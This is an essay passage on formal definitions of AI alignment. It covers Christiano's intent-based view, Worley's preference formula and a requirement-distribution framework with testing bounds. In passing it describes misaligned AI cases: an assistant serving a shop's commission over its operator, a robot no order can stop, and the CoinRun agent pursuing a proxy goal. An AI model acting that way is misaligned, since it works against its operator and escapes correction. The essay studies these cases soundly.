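Whether a trained policy pursues reward matters more for the proxy than for the intended return. Designers can score any policy by the intended reward, even one that pursues no reward. But theorems about the optimal policy for a proxy predict a trained system's behaviour only if training produces a policy close to the optimal one.

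### Alignment as what a system tries to do

In 2018 Christiano defined alignment without referring to return. On his definition, an AI is aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. An aligned AI may still misunderstand an instruction or lack knowledge, because the definition concerns its motives and not its competence.

Suppose an operator wants oranges, which have a reward of 1, and not apples, which have a reward of 0. One assistant buys apples because it believes the operator likes them. Its regret is 1, but Christiano would call it aligned. Another buys oranges because the shop pays it a commission on them. Its regret is 0, but it is not trying to help the operator. If the shop moves the commission to apples, the second assistant's regret will rise to 1, while the first will switch to oranges once the operator corrects it. Intent is therefore a better guide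 to how an assistant will act in new situations, but return is easier to measure.

Christiano accepted that the definition is imprecise because it is unclear what "trying" and "wants" mean for an AI. Carey's robot with the reversed sign is a difficult case because in one sense it is trying to serve the human, yet no order from the human can stop it. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning makes "trying" precise, but only within a model that someone else has to specify correctly.

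Gordon Worley makes a different complaint. He objects that the formal statements by Leike and colleagues and by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues are precise but not general, because they assume a system built with particular machine learning methods. He starts instead from preferences over a set of choices. If U_H is the person's utility and U_A the AI's, the AI is aligned when, for all choices *x* and *y*,

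U_H(x) ≤ U_H(y) implies U_A(x) ≤ U_A(y).

Worley wants the AI to be free to have preferences where the person is indifferent, but this formula forbids it, because a tie in the person's preferences satisfies the inequality in both directions. An AI that is indifferent between all choices also satisfies the formula. Making both inequalities strict would solve both problems. His final version is not fully general either, because it requires the AI and the person each to have a model of the other's values and assumes that the AI is conscious.

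The complaint applies more to the proxy than to the intended return. A proxy exists only if developers train on one, but any system that acts in an environment has a policy, which designers can score by the intended return however they built the system.

### A distribution over requirements

In *Alignment via Generalization* (2026), Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Amnon Shashua define the alignment problem as the gap between the intended objective and the proxy. They propose replacing the single proxy with many specific requirements, then testing whether success on some of them extends to others. They call the framework Aligned-PAC learning, after "probably approximately correct" learning, the standard theory of how well a model trained on examples will do on new ones.

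The motivating example is a car that learns by imitating human drivers. Suppose model A's average loss is 0.001 lower than model B's in ordinary driving, but 1 higher in a hazard that occurs once in 100,000 situations. Model A has the lower average loss overall, although it is far more dangerous.

In their framework, each requirement is a triple (ℓ, D, τ). The loss ℓ measures one aspect of behaviour, D is a distribution of situations in which it matters, and τ is the highest acceptable average loss. The requirements themselves come from a distribution T. The aim is to find a model *h* that minimises

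P( E[ℓ(h, x)] > τ ),

where the expectation is over situations *x* from D and the probability is over requirements from T. This is the chance that the model violates a randomly drawn requirement. Smoother imitation of routine driving earns nothing once that requirement is satisfied, so it cannot make up for hitting a pedestrian. The thresholds can also express some goals that no single reward can, such as the taxi's limit on expected energy use.

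But requirements can still trade against one another, because the probabilities in T act as weights. If all the safety requirements together make up 1 per cent of T, a model that violates every one of them and satisfies the rest scores only 0.01.

### How much testing a guarantee takes

To measure how well success extends to new requirements, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua use a smoother penalty. If r_t(h) is the model's average loss on requirement *t*, the penalty is zero when r_t(h) is at most τ_t and (r_t(h) − τ_t)² otherwise. Losses and thresholds lie between 0 and 1. Let Risk(h; T) be the average penalty over all requirements and Risk(h; T_tr) the average over those used in training. The misalignment gap is

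G(h) = Risk(h; T) − Risk(h; T_tr).

A small gap is reassuring only if the training risk is small too, since a model that fails everywhere can have a gap of zero.

To estimate the gap, evaluators draw N new requirements from T and test the model on *k* fresh examples of each. They do the same for N random draws from the training requirements, then subtract one average penalty from the other. The estimate is within ε of the true gap with probability at least 1 − δ if

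N = 8 ln(4/δ)/ε² and k = 1/ε, both rounded up.

For an error of 0.1 and 95 per cent confidence, N is (8 × ln 80)/0.01, or 3,506, and *k* is 10. The evaluation takes 3,506 new requirements and 2 × 3,506 × 10 = 70,120 examples. Each average can be off by 0.025 because the requirements are a random sample, and by another 0.025 because ten examples measure a requirement only roughly. The errors in the two averages add up to 0.1.

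An error of 0.1 is large because the penalty is squared. A model that satisfied every training requirement but exceeded the threshold on every new one by 0.3 would have a gap of only 0.09, which the test might not detect. Reducing the error to 0.01 takes about 350,000 new requirements and 70 million examples. With a more elaborate estimator, the number of examples grows as 1/ε² instead of 1/ε³, and no method can improve on that rate in the worst case.

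A pass-or-fail test needs far fewer examples. It can use 35 for each of 60 new requirements, or 2,100 in all. If a model's true loss exceeds the threshold by more than 0.1 on over a tenth of the requirements, it then has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing them all. However, a good model can fail by chance if its true loss is close to a threshold. Evaluators must also freeze the model before running either test. If developers use the results to improve it, they need new requirements for the next test.

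Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua train models repeatedly, each time giving more weight to the requirements that earlier models violated, and then pick one of the models at random for each use. If some model satisfies every requirement by a margin, and each round of training finds a good enough model for the current weights, the mixture satisfies all the training requirements on average. The number of rounds could be a problem, because the theorem requires about 24,000 for 100 requirements, a margin of 0.1 after allowing for imperfect training, and 95 per cent confidence.

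The guarantee does not extend to new requirements. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua say the principal open question is how many training requirements a model needs before success on them carries over to new ones. They also leave open how to train reliably under changing weights and how to choose requirements that represent what people want. An AI could propose requirements, but it might share blind spots with the model under test.

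The CoinRun agent shows why that choice matters. Suppose one requirement in 1,000 puts the coin somewhere other than the end of the level. A sample of 3,506 requirements would probably include a few of these, but failing all such requirements would add at most 0.001 to the agent's average penalty, a hundredth of the permitted error. To catch the failure, the designers would have to give misplaced coins much more weight, so they would need to suspect beforehand that the agent might be running to the end of the level.
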